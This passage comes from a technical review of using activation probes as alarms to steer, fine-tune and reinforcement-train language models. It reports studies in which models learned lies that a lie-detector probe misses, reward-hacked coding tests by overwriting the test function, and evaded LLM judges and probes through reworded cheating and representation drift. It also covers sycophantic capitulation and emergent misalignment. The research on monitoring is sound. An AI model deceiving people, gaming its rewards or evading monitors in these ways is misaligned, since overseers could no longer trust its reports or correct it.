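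The examples may explain part of this. They differed in whether the thing existed, but hardly at all in whether the model admitted not knowing it, so the direction reflected existence more than the admission. Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the model's output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", which cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Rotating a detection direction by 15 degrees towards a refusal direction also helped. The model then declined 73% of new questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible-sounding fabrications, and wrongly declined about 2% of real ones.

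When instructions conflicted, the direction that best separated the outcomes was also a poor choice for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from the developer and the user, such as to reply in JSON (a data format) and to reply in plain prose. Across four such conflicts, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of usable replies. Steering with the best-separating direction raised this only to 15.6%.

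They then trained one probe per conflict and averaged the four directions, which raised the figure to 53.0%. At a lower steering strength, the averaged direction reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached only 11–26%. Averaging probably cancels some of what is specific to each conflict, such as the difference between JSON and prose, and keeps what the four share. Steering still had almost no effect in two of the eight test settings, which covered each conflict with its instructions assigned both ways round.

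In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction in which to change the activations, and none worked. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning that it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe on its activations did help in deciding which answers to trust. Of the 70% of answers that the probe rated highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% for a selection based on features such as length and the model's confidence.

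Kirin tried steering with the probe's weights, a rescaled version of them, a difference of means, the gradient of a probe's score and three trained adapters. None consistently changed how often the model succeeded. One adapter had earned a higher reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of equal size. The tests were small and could have missed a modest benefit. Yeung and Ramaswamy's small steering test on arithmetic also found no detectable effect.

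### Directions that do steer

The clearest successes outside refusal involve the form of the output. Gemma 2-2B routinely wraps JSON in formatting marks that can break other software. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for those marks from the weights for an opening brace to get a direction. Adding this direction removed the marks from every reply. None of 100 random directions or 10 unrelated word-pair directions had any effect.

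Output language is similarly easy to change. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) steered seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one test on Qwen 3.5-2B, steering along the English-to-Chinese direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size.

Truthfulness is harder to change by steering. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a probe direction for correctness on 617 questions that invite common misconceptions. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", a difference of 9.1 points. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and steering along a perpendicular one changed it by 0.3. The probe direction clearly affects the answers, but the error rate was 56% without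 steering, so pushing towards "correct" lowers it by only about four points. In five other models, the difference between the two strongest pushes ranged from 2.8 to 10 points.

Steering changes correctness on questions about popular myths but not in arithmetic. This may be because the model gives both the myth and the truth a fair probability, so steering can change which one it outputs. In arithmetic, steering can't do the calculation for the model. This explanation fits the finding that steering mostly promotes likely words, but nobody has tested it directly by comparing the two tasks.

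Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. To find an activation direction for this behaviour, they compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question, so that topic and difficulty couldn't explain the difference. Ablating the direction in Qwen2.5-7B reduced switches to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% CI 1.2 to 8.3), or about a quarter of such switches.

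That direction had an AUROC of 0.778. Ablation had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction reached 0.710 and only just passed the threshold Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance, or in a smaller Qwen model, where the direction failed the threshold. They conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects the model's behaviour. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the perfect detector of invented names is a counterexample. A high AUROC is probably more informative when the examples differ only in the behaviour.

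An operator has to run a steering test to find out whether a behaviour responds to steering, because the angle between the direction that detects the behaviour and the direction that controls it is not a reliable guide. Galeone and colleagues hoped that a small angle would identify steerable behaviours, but when they built the two directions separately, the directions were close to perpendicular for steerable and unsteerable behaviours alike. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes for the values a text emphasises were also nearly perpendicular to the vectors that changed this emphasis.

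### What else the edit changes

Changing the activations too strongly ruins the text. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, compliance with the developer seemed to double to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. Srivastav found that strong edits in late layers often caused similar breakdowns. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. The average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the topic fell to nearly half with steering.

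Milder edits can leave the text fluent but still change behaviours they weren't meant to. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score every reply on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points.

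Much of this came from one trade-off, in which steering made replies either longer and more elaborate or shorter and blunter. Some effects were lopsided, as when steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. An operator who steers the retailer's assistant to admit doubt could therefore get shorter answers that leave out the return deadline.

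A common safety check is to confirm that a steering vector points away from the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that this doesn't predict the effect on refusal. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because similarity is symmetric, while steering one behaviour can affect a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. Their own method estimates how a change in activations would spread through the unsteered model and uses probes to read the result. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the major cases it flagged, which is accurate enough to decide what to test first.

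Ablation has side effects too. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, most general test scores barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, consistently fell. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced that loss by penalising changes to harmless replies while they searched for a direction.

Ablation can also fail because other parts of the model produce the same behaviour, as with the refusals that persisted after the safety direction was ablated. Ablating several directions is also inconclusive, because they can interact. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular, since later layers may combine them.

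### An alarm that reads its own edit

Like ablation, steering along the probe direction can silence the alarm without changing the behaviour. The refund message that scored 0.94 has a raw score of about 2.75 before the sigmoid. If the probe's weight vector has length 1, steering with α = −1 at the layer the probe reads subtracts 1 from the raw score. The final score falls to 0.85, below the threshold of 0.9, so the alarm no longer fires, but the message may still give the wrong date.

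Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction in five models, and detection fell to chance in all of them. As they say, this shows that the direction is necessary for detection, but it doesn't show that the models need it to answer correctly. The evidence that it affects answers comes from their steering test.

Moving the alarm to a later layer may not help, because the residual stream carries the edit forward. Reading the activations just before the edit avoids this problem. The score then still indicates which replies the original alarm would have flagged, but a separate test is needed to check whether the edit fixed them.

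### Controls for a claim of success

- *Random directions of equal size.* Any large enough push changes the output. Use many random directions, since a single one may happen to do nothing or to cause unusual damage, and include a run with no edit. A direction can beat a random one just because the random one made the model worse.
- *Directions for unrelated concepts.* The cat and weather directions in the blackmail test served this purpose.
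- *An outcome measured without the probe.* The retailer can use the refund ledger again, on conversations that played no part in choosing the direction or its strength.
- *A separate count of broken and evasive replies.* A model that stops answering makes fewer false statements. Aamir and Bin Adil found that merging wrong answers with withdrawn ones could reverse the result of a comparison.
- *A plain instruction in the prompt.* If telling the assistant to check the ledger before it confirms a refund works as well, the retailer can leave the activations alone and keep its alarm intact.

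## What happens when an alarm guides fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, makes a lasting change, whereas steering works only while an operator keeps applying it. A developer can use an alarm to influence which replies the model learns to prefer, add the alarm's score to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), or add or remove a direction in the activations during training. All three methods have improved models' behaviour in some experiments, but in others the model kept misbehaving and the alarm stopped detecting it.

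### A lie detector that calls in the reviewers

Suppose the retailer wants to fine-tune its assistant on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Quick reviewers can't check the refund ledger, so they tend to prefer the reassuring lie. Careful reviewers do check it, but paying them to review every pair would cost too much. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, tests a compromise in which a probe decides which replies the careful reviewers see.

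Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains some background facts, a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the false reply denies any incident. The procedure has five steps:

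1. Careful reviewers label 5% of the examples as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a linear probe on them.
2. The probe scores the replies in the remaining examples. Careful reviewers judge the flagged replies and quick reviewers judge the rest.
3. A lie that the probe misses earns a reward of 2, a truthful reply earns 1, and a lie that it catches earns −1. These rewards determine which reply in each pair is likely to be preferred.
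4. The developer briefly fine-tunes the model on the preferred replies. The result is called the reference model.
5. The developer trains the reference model further on the preferences.

There were no human reviewers in the experiment. A formula simulated their choices:

P(truth preferred) = e^R(truth) / (e^R(truth) + e^R(lie))

With these rewards, an uncaught lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie beats it about 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%, but its rewards work out to 12%). So the highest-scoring strategy is to tell lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave wanted to know when training would lead to this strategy.

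They compared two training algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, using only replies already in the dataset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning the model learns from replies it writes during training. For GRPO, a reward model first learns from the preferences how to score replies. The language model then writes eight replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

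Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its replies. With GRPO, more than 85% of replies were deceptive once the probe's true positive rate fell below about 75%. In one run with a true positive rate of 57%, 93% of the sampled replies were lies, compared with 8% in a run with a rate of 95%. With DPO, deception stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates.

### Accuracy, exploration and staying close to the reference model

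The GRPO models with the worst results had apparently learned which lies get past the probe. Imitating the reviewers' average preference can't explain how often they lied. At a true positive rate of 70%, the simulated reviewers prefer the lie in about 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 12% = 30% of pairs. A reward model that didn't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones would therefore favour the truth, but these GRPO models lied far more than 30% of the time.

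GRPO gives a model more chances than DPO to learn to evade the probe, because it compares the reward model's scores for eight replies to the same question. DPO has one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to separate the features that evade the probe from everything else in the reply. The DPO models' deception rates rose gradually as the probe got worse, roughly in line with the reviewers' average preference.

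A more accurate probe helps partly because fewer lies go uncaught. If it catches 95% of lies, the reward model is trained on few examples of the lies that earn a reward of 2, so it has little chance to learn what they have in common. When Cundy and Gleave trained a stronger reward model directly on the true rewards, the probe had to be more accurate to keep the language model honest. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore need to improve the probe too.

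The third influence is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. GRPO maximises

J = R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities that π gives to replies have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how much this counts. With a true positive rate near 70% and β below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that the probe missed. As β rose, deception fell towards zero. With a true positive rate near 90%, β made much less difference. The penalty presumably helped because the reference model was fairly honest, and it would be much less use with a reference model that lied.

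At the lowest setting, β = 0.001, every reply followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The model had learned to repeat wording that scored well, much as the Countdown model did when its reward came from a probe.

In these experiments, the probe always scored replies using the original model's activations, so the fine-tuned model could evade it only by writing different lies, not by changing how it encoded them. Most lies from the run with the 57% probe scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

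### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the procedure on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15, so that large and small models moved about equally far from their reference models.

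With the probe set to a true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in the one with 405 billion. For Llama, the trend was robust only when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, and the largest model had only one training run. The measure counts deceptive replies that score below a fixed threshold of 99.9%, so a lower figure can mean fewer lies or lies that are easier to catch.

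The trend could easily have gone the other way, because larger reward models might better learn the quick reviewers' preference for undetected lies. They did learn it better when the probe missed many lies. But the larger reference models produced fewer undetected lies before reinforcement learning began, and this appears to have outweighed the reward models' better learning.

The procedure is much less practical when the probe's training data differ from the fine-tuning data. A retailer is unlikely to have thousands of labelled lies about refunds, so it might train its probe on a public dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by training probes on two other datasets, one of questions that pressure a model to lie and the other of simple true and false facts. The table gives the share of honest replies flagged at a true positive rate of 90%, and how many of the 9,900 honest replies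 in the retailer example would be flagged at each rate.

| Model and probe | False positive rate | Honest replies sent to careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe trained on matching data | 0.3% | about 30 |
| Llama, probe trained on other data | 3.7–14% | about 370–1,390 |
| Qwen, probe trained on matching data | 1.9% | about 190 |
| Qwen, probe trained on other data | 43–67% | about 4,260–6,630 |

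The fine-tuned models were about as honest with the transferred probes as with the matching ones, but reviewers lost time that the probe was supposed to save. The team had a similar problem when they trained a probe on other models' replies and applied it to replies by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model itself. At high true positive rates, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies.

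A developer could avoid the expense of review by rejecting every flagged reply. Honest replies that set off the alarm then also earn −1, which teaches the model to avoid both deceiving and sounding deceptive. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again when the true positive rate passed 90%, as false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise, even with a transferred probe that flagged up to half of the honest replies. Because these results conflict, a developer whose alarm has a high false positive rate shouldn't count on the more favourable one.

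Both studies used the same dataset, in which every lie contradicts something in the prompt. A monitor that reads the text can easily catch such lies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. The procedure would be more valuable for lies about hidden information, but neither study tested those.

### Ranking replies or penalising activations

Cundy and Gleave's probe affects training only through the choice of preferred replies. A probe's score can also be put in the loss, so that training acts on the activations directly. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions.

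In the ranking method, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe scored them for toxicity. For each comment, DPO then trained the model to prefer the reply with the lowest score over the one with the highest. The share of toxic replies fell from 0.23 to 0.14. When an ordinary text classifier ranked the replies instead, the share fell to 0.11.

For the penalty method, they fine-tuned the model to imitate toxic comments and tried to limit the damage with this loss:

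L = L(imitation) + λ · s

Here s is the probe's score, and λ, the weight of the penalty, is set to 1. Imitation alone raised toxicity from 0.22 to 0.38, and adding the penalty reduced this only to 0.35.

They also checked whether toxicity was still detectable afterwards, using probes that had played no part in training and new probes trained on the fine-tuned model:

| Fine-tuning method | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
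|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ranked by text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, ranked by one probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Ranking with a probe thus left toxicity easier to detect than ranking with a text classifier did. But each row comes from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts. The difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three replies, which could easily be chance, and the fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is only nine replies. The two methods were also used differently, since one trained the model to be less toxic while the other trained it on toxic text.

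There is still a good reason to expect the route to matter. With s = sigmoid(w·h + b), the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation h is

∂(λs)/∂h = λ · s(1 − s) · w

Training with the penalty pushes the activations h opposite to the probe direction w. Any weight change that shifts h this way lowers the penalty, even if the model's output stays the same. In Wehner and Fritz's penalty method, some of the activations came from toxic comments in the training data. The words of these comments were fixed, so the model could lower the penalty on them only by encoding the words differently, while the rest of the loss trained it to write them.

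When the probe only ranks replies, it does so before DPO begins, and no gradient passes through it. The DPO loss depends only on how probable the model makes each of the two replies, so the model has to change what it is likely to write to lower that loss. It can still learn wording that the probe misjudges, as the GRPO models did, but merely encoding the same reply differently does not lower the loss. Wehner and Fritz suggest a further reason, which is that the model may need to keep the features the probe reads in order to tell preferred from rejected replies.

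### A probe that keeps up with the model

Including a probe in the loss can work if the developer keeps refitting the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes replies during training and a probe scores the activations that produced them. Each token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z is the probe's raw score and a positive z indicates harm or dishonesty. The penalty is zero when z is at or below −1. A KL term discourages other changes to the model.

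After each update to the model, the researchers refitted the probe for several steps, running the same labelled texts through the current model. If the model had merely changed how it encoded harmful replies, its encoding of the labelled harmful texts would probably have changed too, and the refitted probe would have adapted to the change.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probes reduced harmfulness substantially. The researchers also used refitted probes to train Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against dishonesty. Its score on a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, and to 0.70 and 0.75 with two kinds of probe sets. They picked the best version of each model by its score on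 the same 100 test prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

The harmlessness training had odd side effects, because the penalty gives the model no example of a good answer. When asked how to make a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the replies to harmful requests, and many of the other replies were broken text, particularly from Mistral 7B. After the honesty training, by contrast, the model answered coherently and challenged false premises more often.

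Fine-tuning a model with gradients from a probe doesn't necessarily teach it to evade the probe. But the method needs labelled examples that still represent the failure, and refitting the probes on old examples won't help much if the model develops a new kind of lie. The researchers also didn't test the method against attackers who adapt to the probes.

### Adding the trait in order to avoid it

A developer can also shape the activations during fine-tuning without using a probe to evaluate anything. To stop a model from picking up a trait, the method introduced in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) adds the trait's direction during training and removes it afterwards. The direction is a difference of means. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers can extract the direction automatically from a plain description of the trait and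 can also use it for monitoring.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B and called it positive preventative steering. They fine-tuned the model on harmful answers to everyday questions, such as advice to open someone's mind by manipulating and isolating them. During training, they added 2v to the activations at layer 20, where v is the vector for "evil". They then removed the vector, and a judge model rated the fine-tuned model's replies for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with the vector. With milder training data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3.

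Ordinary fine-tuning on such data pushes the activations along v, because that makes the harmful answers more likely. If the developer adds v to the activations during training, the weights don't have to change as much. If the developer adds too much, the activations move further than the training data require, and training adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between v and the direction in which training would move the activations. At the start of training, it was 0.012 without the added vector and −0.021 with it.

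They then changed the gradient directly instead of adding the vector. Forcing the gradient's component along v to point away from the trait kept the evil score at 0.5 after one round of training, compared with 90.0 normally. Deleting the component left the score at 89.6, so the model could evidently learn the trait without any direct push along v.

The method also hindered harmless learning. When the harmful answers were all in capital letters, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after ordinary fine-tuning but only 50.8% after fine-tuning with the vector. Adding 9v lowered the evil score to 2.8, but settings this strong also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

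The method barely worked on hallucination, which is closer to the retailer's problem, lowering the score from 99.3 to 86.0. The hallucination vector had shifted the gradient strongly, so the size of the shift didn't predict this poor result. The retailer would have to run the fine-tuning and check the replies to find out whether the method works for false refund claims.

### Removing a concept during training

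Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), takes the opposite approach. The developer chooses a set of directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout training:

h′ = h − V Vᵀ h

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1. With a single column, this is the ablation formula from the previous section. The gradients pass through the same projection, so the model has to learn the task without using those directions. After training, the developer stops ablating and hopes the new behaviour doesn't depend on the concept. This differs from ablating a finished model, where later layers may already rely on what the ablation removes.

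The most useful comparison of preventative steering and concept ablation is in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested both in nine setups. The training data in each setup combined a trait the model should learn with one it shouldn't. In one, the data gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally harmful. On average, preventative steering had one of the best trade-offs of any existing method between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, while concept ablation did worse. But the results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals were wide.

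Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, attach it during fine-tuning and then discard it. Variants of this method had the best average trade-offs, but the intervals are wide, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

### Choosing features that matter

All these methods depend on choosing the right directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested how much a feature's causal role matters in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, which made it misbehave in 40% of its replies to unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment.

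The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that had changed most between the original and the misaligned model. This showed only a correlation, so they steered with each candidate feature and kept the twenty that could both cause misbehaviour in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning, penalising the model whenever any of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

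A moderate penalty cut misaligned replies from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A much stronger one cut them to 2.8%, but made 12% of replies incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, one fairly strong setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points, while the models still learned the narrow task about as well. Penalising random features, or features picked only because they had changed a lot, had a weaker effect or none.

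In longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties on the tested features. The evidence suggests that the model had begun to use other features in the same layer. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu found some of these and penalised them too, misalignment stayed lower. A developer who stops checking after the first good result could therefore miss misalignment that returns later.

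Directions can also fail to carry over from one fine-tuned model to another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that when Olmo-3.1-32B was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misbehaviour, but ablating a direction from a version fine-tuned on insecure code increased it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's finance features did work for other kinds of training data, so transfer is possible, but a developer has to test it each time.

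### Using the old alarm on the new model

After any of this training, the developer has a changed model and a probe built for the old one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well frozen probes work after routine updates not meant to evade them. It tested this on two models, using probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal.

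Fine-tuning with adapters lowered the probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update that Duan tested, and in 54% when the model had first been compressed to lower-precision numbers. In about 14% of combinations, the AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Compression alone caused no such failures. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

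New probes trained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost accuracy in the 42 cases Duan checked. The information was still in the models, but fine-tuning had moved it away from the old probe direction, a change called representation drift.

Another repair needs no new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then takes A·h as input instead of the new activation h. In a separate set of tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC.

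Drift makes it harder for the retailer to judge its own fine-tuning. Suppose the alarm used to flag 142 replies in 10,000 and now flags 40. The assistant may be lying less or wording its lies differently, or the probe may no longer fit the model. To test for drift, the retailer can run its old labelled replies through the new model. If the deceptive ones now score lower, the encoding has drifted. The retailer can also run the new replies through the original model, as Cundy and Gleave did, which removes drift from the comparison. If the new replies still score low there, their text has changed, and the retailer can check the refund ledger to see whether they are true.

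A newly trained probe is a weaker check than its AUROC may suggest. After the honesty training with refitted probes, new linear probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as on the original model. But that test used the same kind of labelled examples as the training, so it shows only that the model still encodes the difference between honest and dishonest replies in examples of that kind. To find out whether the probe would catch the model's current lies, the developer has to collect and label some of them.

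## What happens when a model is rewarded for keeping the alarm quiet?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward replies more likely. If the rule has flaws, the developer can lower a reply's reward when an alarm fires. This penalty can go wrong even when it seems to work. One model behaved well throughout training but was much harder to monitor by the end.

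### Penalty, filter or reward

Developers can use a probe's score in training in several ways. They can penalize a reply, either by a fixed amount if its score passes the threshold or in proportion to the score. They can throw out the flagged replies and train on the rest. They can also make the score the main reward, as in the Countdown experiment, where the model learned to imitate the prose of correct answers.

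Suppose the retailer trains its assistant with GRPO, which reinforces replies that score above their group's average. Reviewers working quickly give 3 points to a reassuring lie about a refund, 1 to an honest "I can't confirm that yet" and 0 to a vague reply. The assistant writes two lies, and the probe flags one.

| Reply | Reward without the probe | With a penalty of 3 | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
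| Lie that the probe catches | 3 | 0 | dropped |
| Lie that the probe misses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Honest reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vague reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | 1.75 | 1 | 1.33 |

With either method, the missed lie is the only reply that scores above average, so it is the only one training reinforces. The penalty also makes the caught lie less likely, while the filter provides no training signal about it.

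GRPO adjusts the weights in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x, and A says how far the reply's reward lies above or below the average. The probe's score affects only the number A. No gradient passes through the probe, unlike in the methods described earlier that put the score in the loss. At any one step, all the replies also come from the same weights, so their scores can differ only because their texts differ. One might therefore expect a model to evade the probe only by changing what it writes.

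### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the most thorough test of this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on three tasks with flawed scoring rules. The model discovered how to cheat during training, whereas many earlier studies first prompted or fine-tuned a model to cheat.

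In the coding task, the model solved medium and hard programming problems. It earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, but its own code could replace the function that ran the tests. In the medical task, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, or half a point for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested. In the last task, the model wrote short biographies, and the scoring rule weighted detail so heavily that inventing facts raised the score.

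Wong and colleagues ran each version of the training ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training examples. They counted a coding run as cheating if cheating replies eventually outnumbered correct ones or the model collapsed into useless replies. All ten coding runs without an alarm counted as cheating.

The first alarm used on the coding task was an attention probe trained on general examples of deception, none of which involved this kind of cheating. A much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, was also used as an alarm, judging the replies by reading them. A reply lost 3 points when either alarm fired. Most runs still ended in cheating. With the loophole closed, the models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems than the model had before any training.

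### Errors with a pattern

To test whether the alarms were too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues built artificial ones by flipping some of the correct labels at random, which gave monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% versions did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even though the probe was right 76% of the time on test data and the judge 86%. A model can learn which cheating replies a real monitor tends to miss and write more of them, but it can't exploit random errors this way because they have no pattern.

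Simple arithmetic explains much of what happened with the artificial monitors. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before any penalty. Around the time cheating took hold, an honest attempt solved the problem about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so trying pays better. More generally, let q be the share of problems the model can solve honestly and e the monitor's error rate. Apart from the half-point for compiling, cheating earns 3e and trying earns 3q − 3e, so cheating pays when e is greater than q/2. At a solve rate of 35%, the monitor can afford to be wrong 17.5% of the time. At the 20% rate with which the model began, it can afford only 10%.

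These sums also show that, with the real probe, cheating earned more than trying from the start. On test data the probe caught 51% of the cheating and flagged about 10% of the other replies, which puts the average reward at 1.97 for cheating and 1.26 for trying. The 70% artificial monitor leaves a similar gap, at 1.4 against 0.65, and still did no worse than the probe. With the judge, the two rewards were nearly equal at first, at about 1.48 and 1.45, but the judge became much less accurate during training.

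Developers can't use the artificial monitors, because these require the correct labels, and anyone who has those doesn't need a monitor. But the artificial monitors show that an alarm's test score before training is a poor guide to how well it will hold up as a penalty. Though four language models had roughly similar accuracy as judges on the test set, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy in training. The model trained against the best judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against Qwen3 235B.

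Models evaded the judges mostly by adding text that made the cheating look legitimate. Wong and colleagues found this by having a language model list features of the replies, then checking which ones correlated with the judge's mistakes. Each feature correlated only weakly, so no single trick explains why the judge got worse.

### First the words, then the activations

To separate evasion through wording from representation drift, Wong and colleagues scored the trained model's replies on the original model as well.

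In every run with a probe penalty, the model first changed its wording, learning to cheat in ways the probe had always been bad at catching. Drift began only after cheating had become its usual behaviour. By the end, drift had lowered the probe's score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who examined only the finished model could easily conclude, wrongly, that drift had allowed the cheating to start.

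The drift is surprising because no gradient passed through the probe, and Wong and colleagues note that earlier work had not found it with ordinary reward penalties. It was largest at layer 22, where the probe read the activations, and smaller at layer 18. Probes at layer 9 showed none, and scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. Learning to cheat doesn't explain it, because models trained with a filter also learned to cheat but showed no drift. The penalty therefore seems to be the cause, but it is unclear how a penalty that only compares texts moves activations at one layer.

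A probe trained on examples of this particular kind of cheating, taken from the first three unmonitored runs, worked much better. When the team repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty, the model didn't cheat and the probe's scores didn't drift. With seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed the cheating, but drift lowered the scores by 0.32, more than with the general probe. Such a large difference is odd, because seeds mainly change the order of the training problems. Repeating whole runs just to build a probe for them would also be too expensive in most real training.

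In another run, the alarm became worse at detecting cheating even though the model never cheated. The team set the general probe's threshold low, so that it flagged about 60% of replies at the start, all of them false alarms. Over 400 steps of training, the flags fell to almost none. The team tested the same probe on stored examples of cheating before and after this training, and the share it caught fell from 89% to 48%. The pressure to stop setting off false alarms had changed the model in a way that also made real cheating harder to detect. If the retailer's assistant went through the same training, its replies would look fine and its alarm would be quiet, but the alarm would miss about half of any lies that appeared later.

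### How much pressure to apply

Wong and colleagues compared the size of the penalties with the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before cheating began. The model cheated less in runs with relatively larger penalties (a correlation of −0.65). Those runs also tended to show more drift, though that link was weaker. Small or rare penalties had almost no effect, since the model could take an occasional penalty and cheat anyway.

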